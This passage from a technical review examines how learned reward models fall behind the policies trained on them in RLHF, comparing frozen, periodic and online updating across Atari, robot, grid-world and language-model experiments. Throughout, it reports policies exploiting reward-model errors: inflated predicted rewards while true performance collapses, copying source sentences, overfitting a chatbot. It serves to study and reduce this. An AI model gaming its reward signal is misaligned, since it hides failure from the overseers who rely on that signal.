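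Ibarz and colleagues kept every label, so their reward model's training data covered the original policy's whole history, including its early mistakes. Labeling throughout training closed the loopholes that the original policy found as it learned to play well, but not those it never came across. A new policy explores differently, and can run into one of these remaining loopholes long before it plays well enough to reach the situations that the labels cover best. Lag can therefore be large from the start, and further training doesn't necessarily reduce it.

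A developer who collects labels once and then trains a policy to the end has the same setup as the 2017 ablation. Someone who downloads a finished reward model, or restarts training with a better algorithm but keeps the old reward model, has the setup that Ibarz and colleagues tested. Leike and colleagues argue that a reward model should be accurate even in situations the policy has never visited, so that it steers the policy towards good situations and away from bad ones. The frozen reward model did not meet that standard in either experiment.

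### The relearning test

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, turned the experiment of Ibarz and colleagues into a general test. They freeze a learned reward function, train a randomly initialised policy on it, and measure the new policy by the true reward. They call a poor result a relearning failure. They argue that when only the original policy behaves well, the method has learned a policy rather than a reward function, and the reward model was only a useful aid in training that policy.

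McKinney and colleagues ran their main experiment in HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for running fast without using too much force. Each run collected 2,000 comparisons, in 50 rounds of 40. The labels were synthetic, drawn at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. Across runs, they varied the policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps, which meant 20,000 to 160,000 steps between rounds of labeling. For each setting, they did ten runs and trained five new policies on each of the resulting reward models.

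With more training between collections, the original policies ran better in the end, but the new policies ran worse. McKinney and colleagues looked at the clips the reward models had learned from. In an example run with 8 million steps, nearly all the clips showed high-reward running, while in one with 1 million steps they ranged from bad to good. They suggest that a reward model trained mostly on good running overfits to it and gives poor guidance to a policy that cannot run yet.

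The arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose that a policy needs 500,000 steps to learn to run well. At 20,000 steps per round, learning takes 25 rounds and yields 1,000 comparisons of clumsy and half-competent movement. At 160,000 steps per round, it takes about 3 rounds and yields about 120. The remaining comparisons are between good runs, which give the reward model little information about how to get moving. A new policy needs that guidance from the start, even though the original policy no longer does.

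The longer gaps between updates came with up to eight times as much total training, which could account for the better running, so this result doesn't show that long gaps are good for the original policy. To isolate the effect of the gap, an experiment would have to hold total training constant and vary only the number of rounds. Still, the result shows that a policy can go 160,000 steps between updates in this task without visible harm. It also shows that a reward model can fail the relearning test even when the policy it was trained with is fine. Such a failure may not matter to a developer who only wants that policy.

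McKinney and colleagues did not see the same pattern in a grid of 10 by 10 cells with a reward in one corner. More training there did not make the new policies significantly worse, although the learned reward did move further from the true one by a measure that ignores differences of scale. They attribute this to the grid's simplicity: the original policy either finds the best behaviour every round or explores so little that reward learning fails altogether, with little in between. It may also matter that they computed the new policy directly from the learned reward instead of training it step by step, so it never went through an early phase when it performed badly and needed guidance.

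In a second grid world, a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside half from an outside half, and the policy earns reward for staying inside. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the data contained few comparisons of what happens outside. When McKinney and colleagues computed new policies from a single frozen reward model, some did substantially better than the originals, but almost as many did substantially worse and earned close to nothing. The reward models had assigned high rewards to places outside that the data hardly covered. The original policies did well despite these errors, so the errors did not show in their scores. Averaging five reward models removed the failures.

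McKinney and colleagues caution that their tasks have simple true rewards, and that the failures in Atari may have a different cause. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) later repeated the freeze-and-retrain procedure on two simulated walking robots. The results were also mixed, but neither robot showed a collapse like the one in Montezuma's Revenge. On the two-legged robot, new policies usually did slightly worse than those trained together with the reward model, which suggests some overfitting to the original policy's behaviour. On the four-legged one, they did worse, equally well or better, depending on the reward model and the number of labels.

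### A frozen reward model that mostly worked

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) provide the best evidence that freezing can be harmless, in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Their method checks each new piece of experience before the policy learns from it, and rejects it if it would lead to behaviour that is worse by the policy's current estimates. To measure the check's effect, they also trained policies without it, on a frozen reward model. They did this in four grid worlds and on three simulated robots, with ten runs each, and compared the results with those of policies trained on the true reward.

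In five of the seven tasks, including all three with robots, policies trained on the frozen reward model matched those trained on the true reward, which Opryshko and colleagues call surprising. The robots' reward models had learned only from the movements of a random policy, much like the reward models in the 2017 ablation. Christiano and colleagues' eight tasks included versions of the same three robots.

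The labels were very different, however. Opryshko and colleagues fitted their reward models to a numerical reward for every step, whereas Christiano and colleagues had 700 comparisons of whole clips. The robots' true rewards are also simple functions of quantities such as speed and effort, so a network with plenty of accurate data from random movement may extrapolate correctly to skilled movement. The problem remains when there are few comparisons. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies preference learning from fixed data sets on movement and navigation tasks, and names overoptimisation of the learned reward as one of two main reasons such methods need so many labels.

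Updating the reward model would also have done harm in Opryshko and colleagues' experiment. They had deliberately planted flaws in the reward that the policies observed during training. The ant robot, for example, got a large bonus for hitting the ground hard while moving fast, as if a sensor had malfunctioned. Random movement almost never triggers this bonus, so the frozen reward model had not learned it, but a model that kept learning from the observed reward would have. New labels usually correct a reward model when people supply them and can recognise an exploit, but here they would have come from the flawed reward.

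The two failures were in grid worlds. In one, the shortest path to the goal crosses a forbidden cell, and the observed reward penalises this only if a supervisor is present. The reward model had trained on a version in which the supervisor was always present. When the supervisor was absent half the time, performance collapsed, and nine of the ten runs ended below the worst run with the true reward. In the other, the policy has to water tomatoes, but it can also step into a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato. With the frozen reward model, the observed reward rose well above the most that watering could earn, while the number of tomatoes actually watered fell.

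Averaging over runs can hide exploitation, as the ant robot experiment shows. In one of its ten runs, the policy exploited errors in the frozen reward model, and the predicted reward rose far above what any policy could truly achieve while true performance collapsed. The effect on the ten-run average was small and not statistically significant. But to a developer who trained only one policy and got a run like this, the predicted reward alone would look like an exceptional success. Only someone who knew the highest reward the task allowed could tell that the prediction was too high.

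## Choosing how often to update the reward model

Developers who can keep collecting labels still have to decide how often to refit the reward model. In the straight-line example, a policy that moves s units between refits loses at most s² points of true reward. Cutting the movement from 4 units to 2 saves up to 12 points, from 2 to 1 saves up to 3, and from 1 to a half saves up to 0.75. Each halving doubles the number of refits needed to cover the same distance, so at some point another refit isn't worth the error it removes.

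More frequent updates don't necessarily require more labels. A developer who can afford 20,000 comparisons can collect them in two batches or in two hundred. The schedule determines which versions of the policy the labelers judge.

### Offline, periodic and online updating compared

Asghari and colleagues compared the three schedules using a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's language model Gemma that had not yet been through RLHF. They had 200,000 training prompts on topics such as writing, coding and maths, with one comparison per prompt. They kept another 1,000 prompts for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation. On each evaluation prompt, the trained policy and the starting policy both write a reply, and the simulated judge gives the probability that the trained policy's reply wins. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 50% means no improvement.

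In the offline arm, Asghari and colleagues saved the policy every 160 batches and kept the version with the best win rate on the tuning prompts. Selecting that version would hide any overoptimisation late in training.

The periodic arm used 400 batches per round, so the 200,000 prompts lasted for seven full rounds and most of an eighth. In the online arm, the policy wrote sixteen replies to each prompt, and the judge compared two chosen at random. After updating the reward model, Asghari and colleagues trained the policy on that pair and on the replies with the highest and lowest scores. They then trained the policy on 64 further prompts using only the reward model's scores.

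Asghari and colleagues' curves show much higher win rates for periodic and online updating than for offline updating with the same number of comparisons. The tenfold reduction in labels that they report comes from a fourth arm, which also chose informative pairs to compare, so it doesn't measure the effect of update frequency.

They also state that periodic updating helps more when the period is shorter. But they tested only the 400-batch period, so a developer can't tell from their experiments how much more a period of 200 or 100 batches would help.

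The extra training that shorter periods require is easier to work out, because the periodic arm retrained both networks from their initial weights on all the data so far. In a run of 3,200 batches, eight rounds process 400, 800, 1,200 and so on up to 3,200 batches, a total of 14,400, or 4.5 times the data. The total is 16.5 times the data with a period of 100 batches, and about 1,600 times with a full retraining after every batch. The online arm avoids this repeated retraining by adjusting the existing networks a little after each batch.

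### Frequent updates did not prevent a collapse

According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier online methods improve for a while and then collapse. A developer can go back to a version from before the collapse or lower the learning rate to delay it, but both gave worse results than a small change to the policy's update rule.

The rule works on pairs of replies. If the reward model gives reply A an 80% chance of beating reply B, A receives a signal of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and B receives 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Training raises the probability of A and lowers that of B in proportion to these signals. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to every signal. If the nudge were 0.05, A would receive 0.35 and B −0.25. With the nudge, the online arm no longer collapsed, and the learning rate did not have to change.

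A plausible reason is that lowering the probability of one reply raises the probability of others, some of which may be incoherent text that the policy has never generated. Raising the probability of a reply reinforces text the policy can already generate. With the nudge, updates that raise a reply's probability outweigh those that lower it.

The exact cause is uncertain, but long gaps between updates can't explain the collapse, because the system updates its reward model after every 64 comparisons. The fix didn't involve fresher labels either. A developer whose policy suddenly gets worse should therefore check the policy's update rule before paying for more frequent labelling.

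The online arm's KL penalty probably helped with stability too. It pulls the policy towards a moving average of its recent weights instead of its initial weights. This limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can eventually go, which suits a schedule that updates the reward model often enough to keep up with the policy.

### Better learning or less exploitation

The higher win rates don't show how much exploitation the frequent updates prevented, because the online arm differed from the offline arm in its labels, its incremental training, its use of the best and worst of sixteen replies, and the nudge. To isolate the effect of the schedule, an experiment would have to change only when the labels arrive.

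Even that experiment would mix the effect of correcting exploitation with the effect of collecting more informative labels. Suppose that a reward model has no errors that a policy can exploit. Its first labels compare mediocre replies, because the starting policy writes nothing better. Once the policy has improved, training it further requires judging which of two good replies is better, and the old labels contain little information about that. Fresh comparisons then speed up learning even with no exploitation to correct.

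A developer can distinguish exploitation from a lack of informative labels by plotting the reward model's score and the judge's win rate over the course of training. If the score rises while the win rate falls, the policy is exploiting the reward model. If both level off, the reward model may only lack informative labels. Asghari and colleagues plot the win rate against the number of comparisons, which can't distinguish the two.

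### Schedules with human labellers

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues compared online and offline collection with paid labellers and found that the benefit of online collection depended on the task. In two tasks, the policy continued a passage from a book in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. When both policies were trained on 5,000 labels, labellers preferred the online policy's text to the offline policy's 50% of the time for the cheerful style and 52% for the descriptive style, so fresh labels made no visible difference. Offline policies trained on 5,000 labels also did about as well as those trained on 20,000, which suggests that the reward was easy to learn.

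In two summarisation tasks with 60,000 labels, labellers preferred the online policy's summaries to the offline policy's 64% of the time for Reddit posts (71% according to the paper's introduction) and 65% for news articles. The offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries. However, Ziegler and colleagues warn that results vary a lot between training runs, and that repeating runs with human labellers is expensive.

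In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic updated the reward model roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each time, they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its replies, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies less varied, they had crowdworkers talk to several versions of the policy at once.

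Bai and colleagues wanted fresh labels because the higher both replies in a pair scored, the less accurately their reward models predicted which one people preferred. They give three reasons: good replies are harder to tell apart, the data contain few of them, and two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores. Labeling replies from a better policy mainly helps with the shortage of data. Even the final reward model, trained on all the data, predicted 74% of comparisons correctly for the original model's replies but only 67% for replies from the weekly policies.

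To test whether the newer data helped, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings and the same number of comparisons, about 44,000. One set of comparisons came entirely from the original model, while the other came in equal parts from the original model, a system that usually picked the reply the reward model scored highest out of 16, and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the gain did not come from a larger data set. But the test doesn't show how much weekly updating added to the best-of-16 data, because the mixture included both. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the quality of their crowdworkers improved during the project.

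Meta followed a similar schedule for *Llama 2* (2023), collecting more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The reward models improved as the batches arrived, and Meta trained five successive versions of the policy, about one for every three batches. To look for exploitation, Meta also scored the policy with a more general reward model trained on public data. It saw no divergence from human preferences and suggested that the repeated updates might be helping, but it had no policy trained without updates for comparison.

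*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper also from Meta, describes 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, built between January 2024 and September 2025, or about one every six weeks. In each cycle, the team collects conversations with the latest model, has annotators compare replies, trains new reward models and then trains the next version. They describe the choice of step size as a compromise between making progress and avoiding overfitting.

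During reinforcement learning, Nie and colleagues use a reward model that scores each reply separately. When they evaluate a new version, they add a second reward model that reads two replies together and picks the better one, which makes it harder to mistake exploitation of the first model for progress. However, both models learn from the same comparisons, so they may share some errors. Seven of the eight versions they tested on the public increased engagement, which was their goal. But people can use a chatbot more without valuing its replies more, and keeping the reward model up to date on engagement doesn't prevent this.

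### The costs of frequent updates

Refitting the reward model often was cheap in the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues. They estimated that computing cost about $25 per run, and that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. The reward model was small and was trained alongside the policy on one inexpensive machine. Language models are much more expensive to update. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) cites this expense as its reason for collecting labels in a few very large batches.

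For the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, one iteration of reinforcement learning took about 330 seconds. A run of 200 to 400 iterations therefore took about 18 to 37 hours, which fits into a weekly cycle but not an hourly one. The developers also have to collect labels, train the reward model and evaluate the result.

Labels also arrive with a delay. Ziegler and colleagues kept at least 1,000 requests queued at their labelling company, and paused the policy's training whenever too few answers had come back. A developer can instead keep training while waiting, but the labels will then be for outputs from an older version of the policy.

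Speed also made quality control harder. By the time the company identified a careless worker, that worker's labels had sometimes already gone into the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues partly blame the online setting for a larger failure. Their summarisers learned to copy whole sentences from the source, apparently because labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy, and nobody noticed in time to penalise it. A bug in the label collection, the reward model or the policy training could also stop the whole system. Ziegler and colleagues recommend collecting labels in batches instead and keeping the reward model frozen between batches.

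A new reward model also disrupts the policy's training. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, the value function, to estimate how much reward will follow from a situation. The policy then learns from the difference between the reward it gets and the reward the value function predicted. If a refit lowers the reward for some behaviour from 1 per step to 0.2, the value function still predicts a reward of about 10 over the next ten steps, but the policy now earns 2. Until the value function adjusts to the new rewards, everything the policy does in that situation looks worse than expected, and the estimates are a poor guide to which action is best.

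For this reason, Christiano and colleagues preferred algorithms that learn from the policy's latest experience. They also found that their robot policies could explore too little when the reward changed, so they adjusted a bonus for varied behaviour. Other algorithms keep old experience in a replay buffer and learn from it many times. The policy then needs less practice, but the buffer stores each step with the reward it received at the time. If the policy once exploited the reward model, the buffer contains many examples of the exploit with high rewards, and the policy can keep learning from them after people have corrected the reward model.

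*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solves this by rescoring the entire buffer every time the reward model changes. In its experiments with simulated walking robots, the policy acts for 20,000 steps, and then a simulated judge compares between 20 and 140 pairs of clips. The reward model trains on all comparisons so far and then recomputes every stored reward. On a four-legged robot with a budget of 1,400 comparisons, rescoring improved performance significantly over ten runs.

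Rescoring needs no new labels, and it takes little compute when the reward model is a small network, as it was here. It only makes the rewards in the buffer match the current reward model, so any errors left in that model spread to the whole buffer. The value function still has to relearn its estimates, but from consistent rewards.

### More labels early or more labels late

A developer also has to decide how to spread the labels over the run. Christiano and colleagues collected many early and fewer later. In Atari, after the first 500 comparisons, they made the labelling rate roughly proportional to

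5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

where T is the number of frames so far. The rate falls to half after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. If one frame counts as one training step, a run of 50 million steps collects about 29% of its remaining labels in the first tenth of training and about 4% in the last tenth. For the simulated robots they used 2 million in place of 5 million, so the rate fell sooner.

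Early labels help because a policy that starts out on a bad reward model may learn habits that it never loses. For the same reason, Christiano and colleagues trained the Atari reward model on the first comparisons before the policy started learning. They used only the most recent 3,000 labels to train it, because a few new labels can have little effect among thousands of old ones.

Ziegler and colleagues used a different formula with a similar effect. If N₀ is the number of labels before training and N the total, the number they wanted by the time a fraction f of training was complete was

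N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − f)²)

Under this schedule, three quarters of the labels collected during training come in the first half. The reward model was refitted after equal numbers of new labels, so the refits also became less frequent. The first came after about 50,000 of the 2 million practice episodes, and for about the last 450,000 the policy trained on an unchanged reward model. This is reasonable if the policy has nearly settled by then. If the policy is still changing quickly, the reward model can fall furthest behind it during this final stretch.

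The evidence for collecting more labels early in training is weak. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, tested constant, falling and rising label rates with the same total number of labels. The falling schedule started with twice as many labels per session as the constant one, and the rising schedule with half as many. Over ten runs per task on simulated robots, neither brought a large gain over the constant rate in most tasks. The experiments used PEBBLE, which has the policy explore varied movements before labelling starts. This may have made the first labels unusually informative under every schedule, so early labels could matter more for a policy that starts with aimless movement.

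Human labellers may not keep to a schedule. Christiano and colleagues blamed a hopping robot's irregular progress on one contractor's departure from the usual labelling schedule. They also suspected that uneven labelling contributed to the weaker results from human labels on Atari games, because a burst of labels covers only the situations the policy is encountering at the time.

### Updating when the policy has moved

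A fixed schedule, such as every week or every 400 batches, relies on a guess about how fast the policy will change. The reward model's lag depends on how far the policy has moved since the last refit, so a developer can measure that movement and refit when it reaches a limit. Refitting more often is not always better. Ackermann and colleagues found that less frequent refits worked better when they refit the reward model without new labels.

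The developer saves a copy of the policy whenever people compare its replies. During training, the KL divergence of the current policy from the latest copy shows how far the policy has moved since the last comparisons. Divergence from the starting policy no longer shows this after the first reward model update.

The square root of the KL divergence is easier to plan with than the divergence itself. Bai and colleagues explain that for small changes to the policy, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root grows roughly in proportion to it. In their runs, the reward model's score rose roughly linearly with this square root for much of training.

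As an invented example, suppose the developer sets the limit at a KL divergence of 4, so its square root can rise to 2, and labelling and refitting take the same time as 100 policy updates. The policy keeps training in the meantime, so the developer has to request the labels 100 updates before the policy reaches the limit.

| Stage of training | Rise in √KL per 100 updates | Updates between label requests | KL after 400 updates without a refit |
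|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 300 | 4 |
| Late, with a low learning rate | 0.1 | 1,900 | 0.16 |
| After a rise in the learning rate | 1 | 100 | 16 |

Refitting the reward model every 400 policy updates would suit the early stage if labels arrived immediately. Late in training, this fixed schedule would refit the model almost five times as often as the divergence limit requires. After the rise in the learning rate, it would let the policy reach four times the permitted divergence. If the policy reaches the limit before the labels arrive, training has to pause, as it did for Ziegler and colleagues.

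Theory gives little help in choosing the limit. At a KL divergence of 4, the coverage number in Huang and colleagues' analysis is at least 55, so their guarantee would allow the reward model's error to grow more than sevenfold, though actual errors may grow much less. For a first estimate, the developer can repeat an experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of the two models. The models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples and then increasingly differed. The KL divergence at which the scores start to differ is a reasonable upper limit, but it may be too high because both reward models can share the same errors.

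After that, the developer can use each refit to check the limit. Suppose the developer sets aside 1,000 of the new comparisons and tests both the old and the refitted reward model on them. If the old model predicts 61% correctly and the refitted one 69%, the old model had fallen behind, and the developer should lower the limit. If the figures are 68% and 69%, the refit gained little, and the limit can probably rise. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a one-point gap could be chance. Comparing the old model's accuracy on new and old replies would be misleading, because Bai and colleagues' final reward model was less accurate on better replies even though it had trained on them.

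The rule also needs a maximum interval between label requests, because a small, well-targeted change in behaviour can do damage while barely raising the KL divergence. The developer in this example might request labels after 2,000 policy updates even if the policy seems to have hardly changed.

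## Retraining in rounds: which data, which reward model, which starting policy

After refitting the reward model a few times, a developer has several batches of comparisons, several reward models and several policies, and must decide which to use in the next round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested these choices in a simulated experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025).

### One round of the experiment

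In each round, the latest policy writes two replies to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picks the better reply in each pair. The researchers then train a new reward model, always from the same initial network, and train a policy on its scores for 6,000 steps.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 or 160 million. The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a public data set for simulating RLHF. Every 300 steps, the current reward model and the gold model scored the policy's replies to 2,000 unseen instructions. Most conditions had eight runs with different random seeds, and one had four.

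The KL penalty hardly restrained the policy. With β at 0.0001, a KL divergence of 200 reduces the reward by only 0.02 points. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200. A developer who uses a stronger penalty would probably see less exploitation, and so less benefit from the later rounds.

### Which comparisons to keep

Wolf and colleagues trained the reward model in each round on all comparisons collected so far (4,000 by the fourth round), on only the newest 1,000, or on a mixed sample of 1,000 drawn equally from every round. The policy always restarted from the original fine-tuned model. Training on all the comparisons gave the highest gold scores, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200, and was already ahead in the second round. The mixed sample did slightly better than the newest comparisons alone.

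All three options avoided the collapse seen in the first round. When the reward model is trained on only the newest comparisons, it has as much data in round four as in round one, and the main difference is which policy wrote the replies. This gives clearer evidence for the value of fresh comparisons than most experiments, which usually change several things at once.

Keeping all the data probably helps mostly because the full set is four times as large as the mixed sample. Gao and colleagues had already found that reward models trained on more comparisons are harder to overoptimise. Wolf and colleagues also tried a mixed sample that included each instruction exactly once, instead of repeating some and missing others, but this helped only slightly.

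Old comparisons also help when the policy restarts, because its replies at first resemble those in the first batch and only later resemble those in the newest one. A reward model fitted only to the newest replies has to extrapolate to the policy's early replies, a weakness that McKinney and colleagues saw with their running robot.

But old comparisons can also do harm if the reward model cannot fit old and new replies at the same time. Suppose that in the straight-line example the policy has moved from 0.5 to 3.5 in steps of 1, with a batch of labels at each position, so the data cover the range from 0 to 4. A line fitted to all four batches is flat and does not push the policy in either direction. A line fitted to only the newest batch has a slope of −3, which pushes the policy back towards the peak at 2. A quadratic fitted to all four batches would recover the true reward.

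Large reward models seem able to do this. Nie and colleagues trained four successive reward models with 70 billion parameters, each on all the comparisons collected by that point. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model predicted correctly, for replies to logged conversations.

| Newest batch in training | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
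|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Every model did much worse on batches that came after its training data. When annotators chatted with the model live, the September reward model predicted their later choices 50% to 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Adding a new batch raised accuracy on that batch and hardly lowered it on the old ones. Nie and colleagues credit this to annotation guidelines that stayed almost the same throughout. They didn't train a model on the newest batch alone, so we can't tell from the table whether the old data helped or just did no harm. Some of the drop on later batches may come from changes in what users talked about.

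*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) adds a little support for mixing. Its reward model got slightly worse when trained only on comparisons between the updated policy and the previous one, although the policy's performance dropped less.

Keeping the data from every round requires no extra labels, but the amount of computation grows with each round, as it does in Asghari and colleagues' periodic retraining. Four rounds process 10 batches in total instead of 4.

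The choice of data is different for methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. Meta used one of these, direct preference optimisation, for its Llama 3 models, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training mainly on the most recent batches so that the data match the current policy. A reward model only has to judge the replies in a comparison, but these methods raise and lower the probability of those replies, so training on an old pair may be wasted on replies that the policy no longer writes.

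The prompts for policy training can go out of date too. In a chat, the prompt includes the conversation so far, including replies from whichever policy was running at the time. Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest model's conversations and one on older prompts. In a test with members of the public, the policy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher engagement per active user, and people used it 1.6% more regularly.

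### Which reward model to train on

A developer can also reuse the old reward models instead of the old comparisons. Wolf and colleagues combined the models from all rounds in three ways: averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their weights to make a single network. The single network takes no more compute to run than one reward model. The other two methods need a score from each round's model for every reply, which means four scores per reply by the last round.

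With reward models of 70 million parameters, none of these methods matched keeping all the comparisons. Averaging the scores was not significantly better than using the latest model alone, and averaging the weights gave similar results except at moderate KL divergences. With 160 million parameters, the average score and the lowest score both worked much better, and by the fourth round they came close to keeping all the comparisons. Perhaps larger models extrapolate better, so old ones are less wrong about new replies, but the experiment doesn't test this.

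The straight-line example shows how an old model can do harm when it is averaged with newer ones. The lines fitted at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 have slopes of 3, 1, −1 and −3, so their average is flat. Averaging the weights gives the same flat line, because a line's weights are its slope and intercept. Taking the lowest of the four lines at each point works far better. Each line is close to the true curve where it was fitted and above it further away, so this minimum stays fairly close to the curve throughout and peaks at 2, the best possible behaviour.

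This works only if the models' scores share a zero point, and training on comparisons does not set one. A model whose scores all happened to be 10 points lower would almost always supply the minimum. Averaging avoids this problem but gives more influence to a model whose scores are more spread out. A developer should therefore put the models on a common scale before combining them. The same applies to an ordinary ensemble, even though its members all learn from the same comparisons and differ mainly by chance.

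### Where the policy starts

Wolf and colleagues tried restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model, continuing from the last policy, and interpolating between the weights at the start and the end of the previous round:

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous end

Setting η to 0 restarts from the original model, and setting it to 1 continues from the last policy.

Restarting was the most robust method. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted improved every round with the same kind of mixed sample of comparisons, so the comparisons did not cause this failure. Interpolated policies improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. Interpolation did much better with the larger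 reward models, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might match or overtake restarting with more rounds.

Overoptimised policies are hard to recover partly because long training makes their replies less varied. Suppose a policy fills nearly every reply with apologies and writes an ordinary reply only once in 10,000 times. If the next round collects 1,000 comparisons, there is only about an 18% chance that any of the 2,000 replies is ordinary. Almost every pair compares two apologetic replies, so the labels give the reward model little reason to score apologies lower. Even if older comparisons correct the reward model, reinforcement learning can't reinforce ordinary replies until the policy writes some, which a restarted policy does from the first step.

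Showing labellers replies from several versions of the policy, as Bai and colleagues did, makes the pairs more varied. In *Llama 2*, Meta reports using both the new model and the previous one to write replies for the next batch of labels. The same labels also let Meta check the new model for regressions.

Continuing from the last policy is probably less risky when rounds are short, because an exploit has less time to crowd out other behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues trained their Atari policies in 500 short rounds without restarting them during the main training run, and those policies recovered from exploits. Asghari and colleagues also kept a single policy throughout their online training. A developer with long rounds can instead go back to a policy saved before people's ratings began to fall. Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart from the original model.

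Restarting each round from the original model limits the final policy to one round of training. After four rounds of 6,000 steps, it has trained for only 6,000 steps and can move no further from the original model than one round allows. The earlier policies affect it only through the replies that people compared.

Meta's teams rely more on data to carry over earlier progress. For Llama 2, Meta had the latest policy write many replies to each prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the next version on these replies, starting again from the base model. At first, each version learned only from the replies of the version just before it, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best replies from all earlier versions. It says this fixed the problem but gives no figures. For each update, Nie and colleagues likewise start from the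 same Llama 3.1 checkpoint, generate new replies to recent user messages, and train on the high-scoring ones.

This can pass on exploits as well as improvements, because replies that the reward model badly overrates are likely to be selected. Selecting replies with the newest reward model reduces this risk.

### How the results changed over four rounds

When Wolf and colleagues kept all the comparisons and restarted the policy, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round, and the policy reached a higher gold score at the same KL divergence. The gains were small for most methods after about three rounds. The gap narrowed more slowly with the mixed sample, and more slowly still with only the newest comparisons. Some overoptimisation remained in the fourth round with every choice they tested.

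Average scores can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring replies, which have the most influence on the policy. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distribution of scores, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They first shift and rescale each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then measure how similar two scores a and b are with a function such as

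k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2)

which is 1 for equal scores and close to 0 for scores that are far apart. If W₁ and W₂ are the average similarities between scores from the same model, for the reward model and the gold model, and B is the average similarity between a score from one and a score from the other, then

MMD² = W₁ + W₂ − 2B

The squared MMD is zero when the two distributions are the same. Suppose the gold model scores half the replies −1 and the other half 1, while the reward model scores 90% of them −1/3 and the other 10% 3. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but the squared MMD is about 0.28 because the reward model's scores have a long upper tail that the gold model's scores lack.

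Within a round, the MMD first fell as the policy's replies came to resemble those in the comparisons, then rose as the replies diverged from them. The rise was fastest in the first round but occurred in all four. A restarted policy can therefore begin a later round with replies unlike those in the newest comparisons, come to produce similar ones, and then diverge again. Refitting the reward model changes when lag becomes harmful, but a policy that trains for long enough can still reach that point.

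A low MMD doesn't guarantee that the reward model is right, because MMD doesn't depend on which reply received which score. In the example, a reward model that gave −1 to every reply the gold model scored 1, and 1 to every reply it scored −1, would have an MMD of zero but rank the replies backwards. In the fourth round, reward models fitted to only the newest comparisons had a consistently low MMD, but policies trained against them earned lower gold scores than policies trained against reward models fitted to all the comparisons.

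Theory doesn't guarantee that more rounds will close the remaining gap. Wolf and colleagues draw on performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they later receive. A reward model is stable if training a policy on it and then refitting it to that policy's replies gives the same reward model. Repeated refitting converges quickly to a stable model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's replies. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, because a slight change in scores can change which reply scores highest. The straight-line policy has the same problem when it moves too far between refits and swings back and forth across the peak.

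### Larger models and other judges

The networks in this experiment were tiny by current standards. The size of the policy may matter little, since Gao and colleagues found that it did not change the shape of the overoptimisation curve. But the size of the reward model does matter, since increasing it from 70 to 160 million parameters brought two ways of combining old models close to the best method. Their ranking could change again with billions of parameters.

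The gold model also applies the same standard in every round. But human labellers may change their minds or receive new instructions, and their old comparisons then contradict the new ones. This gives a developer a reason to drop or relabel old data, but the simulation cannot show the benefit of doing so because its standard never changes.

Regular updates with human labels didn't remove exploitation at Meta either. Nie and colleagues' reward model scored the twelfth version of their chatbot above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user conversations, which was unusually high, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. When they tested this version on the public, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. They concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model.

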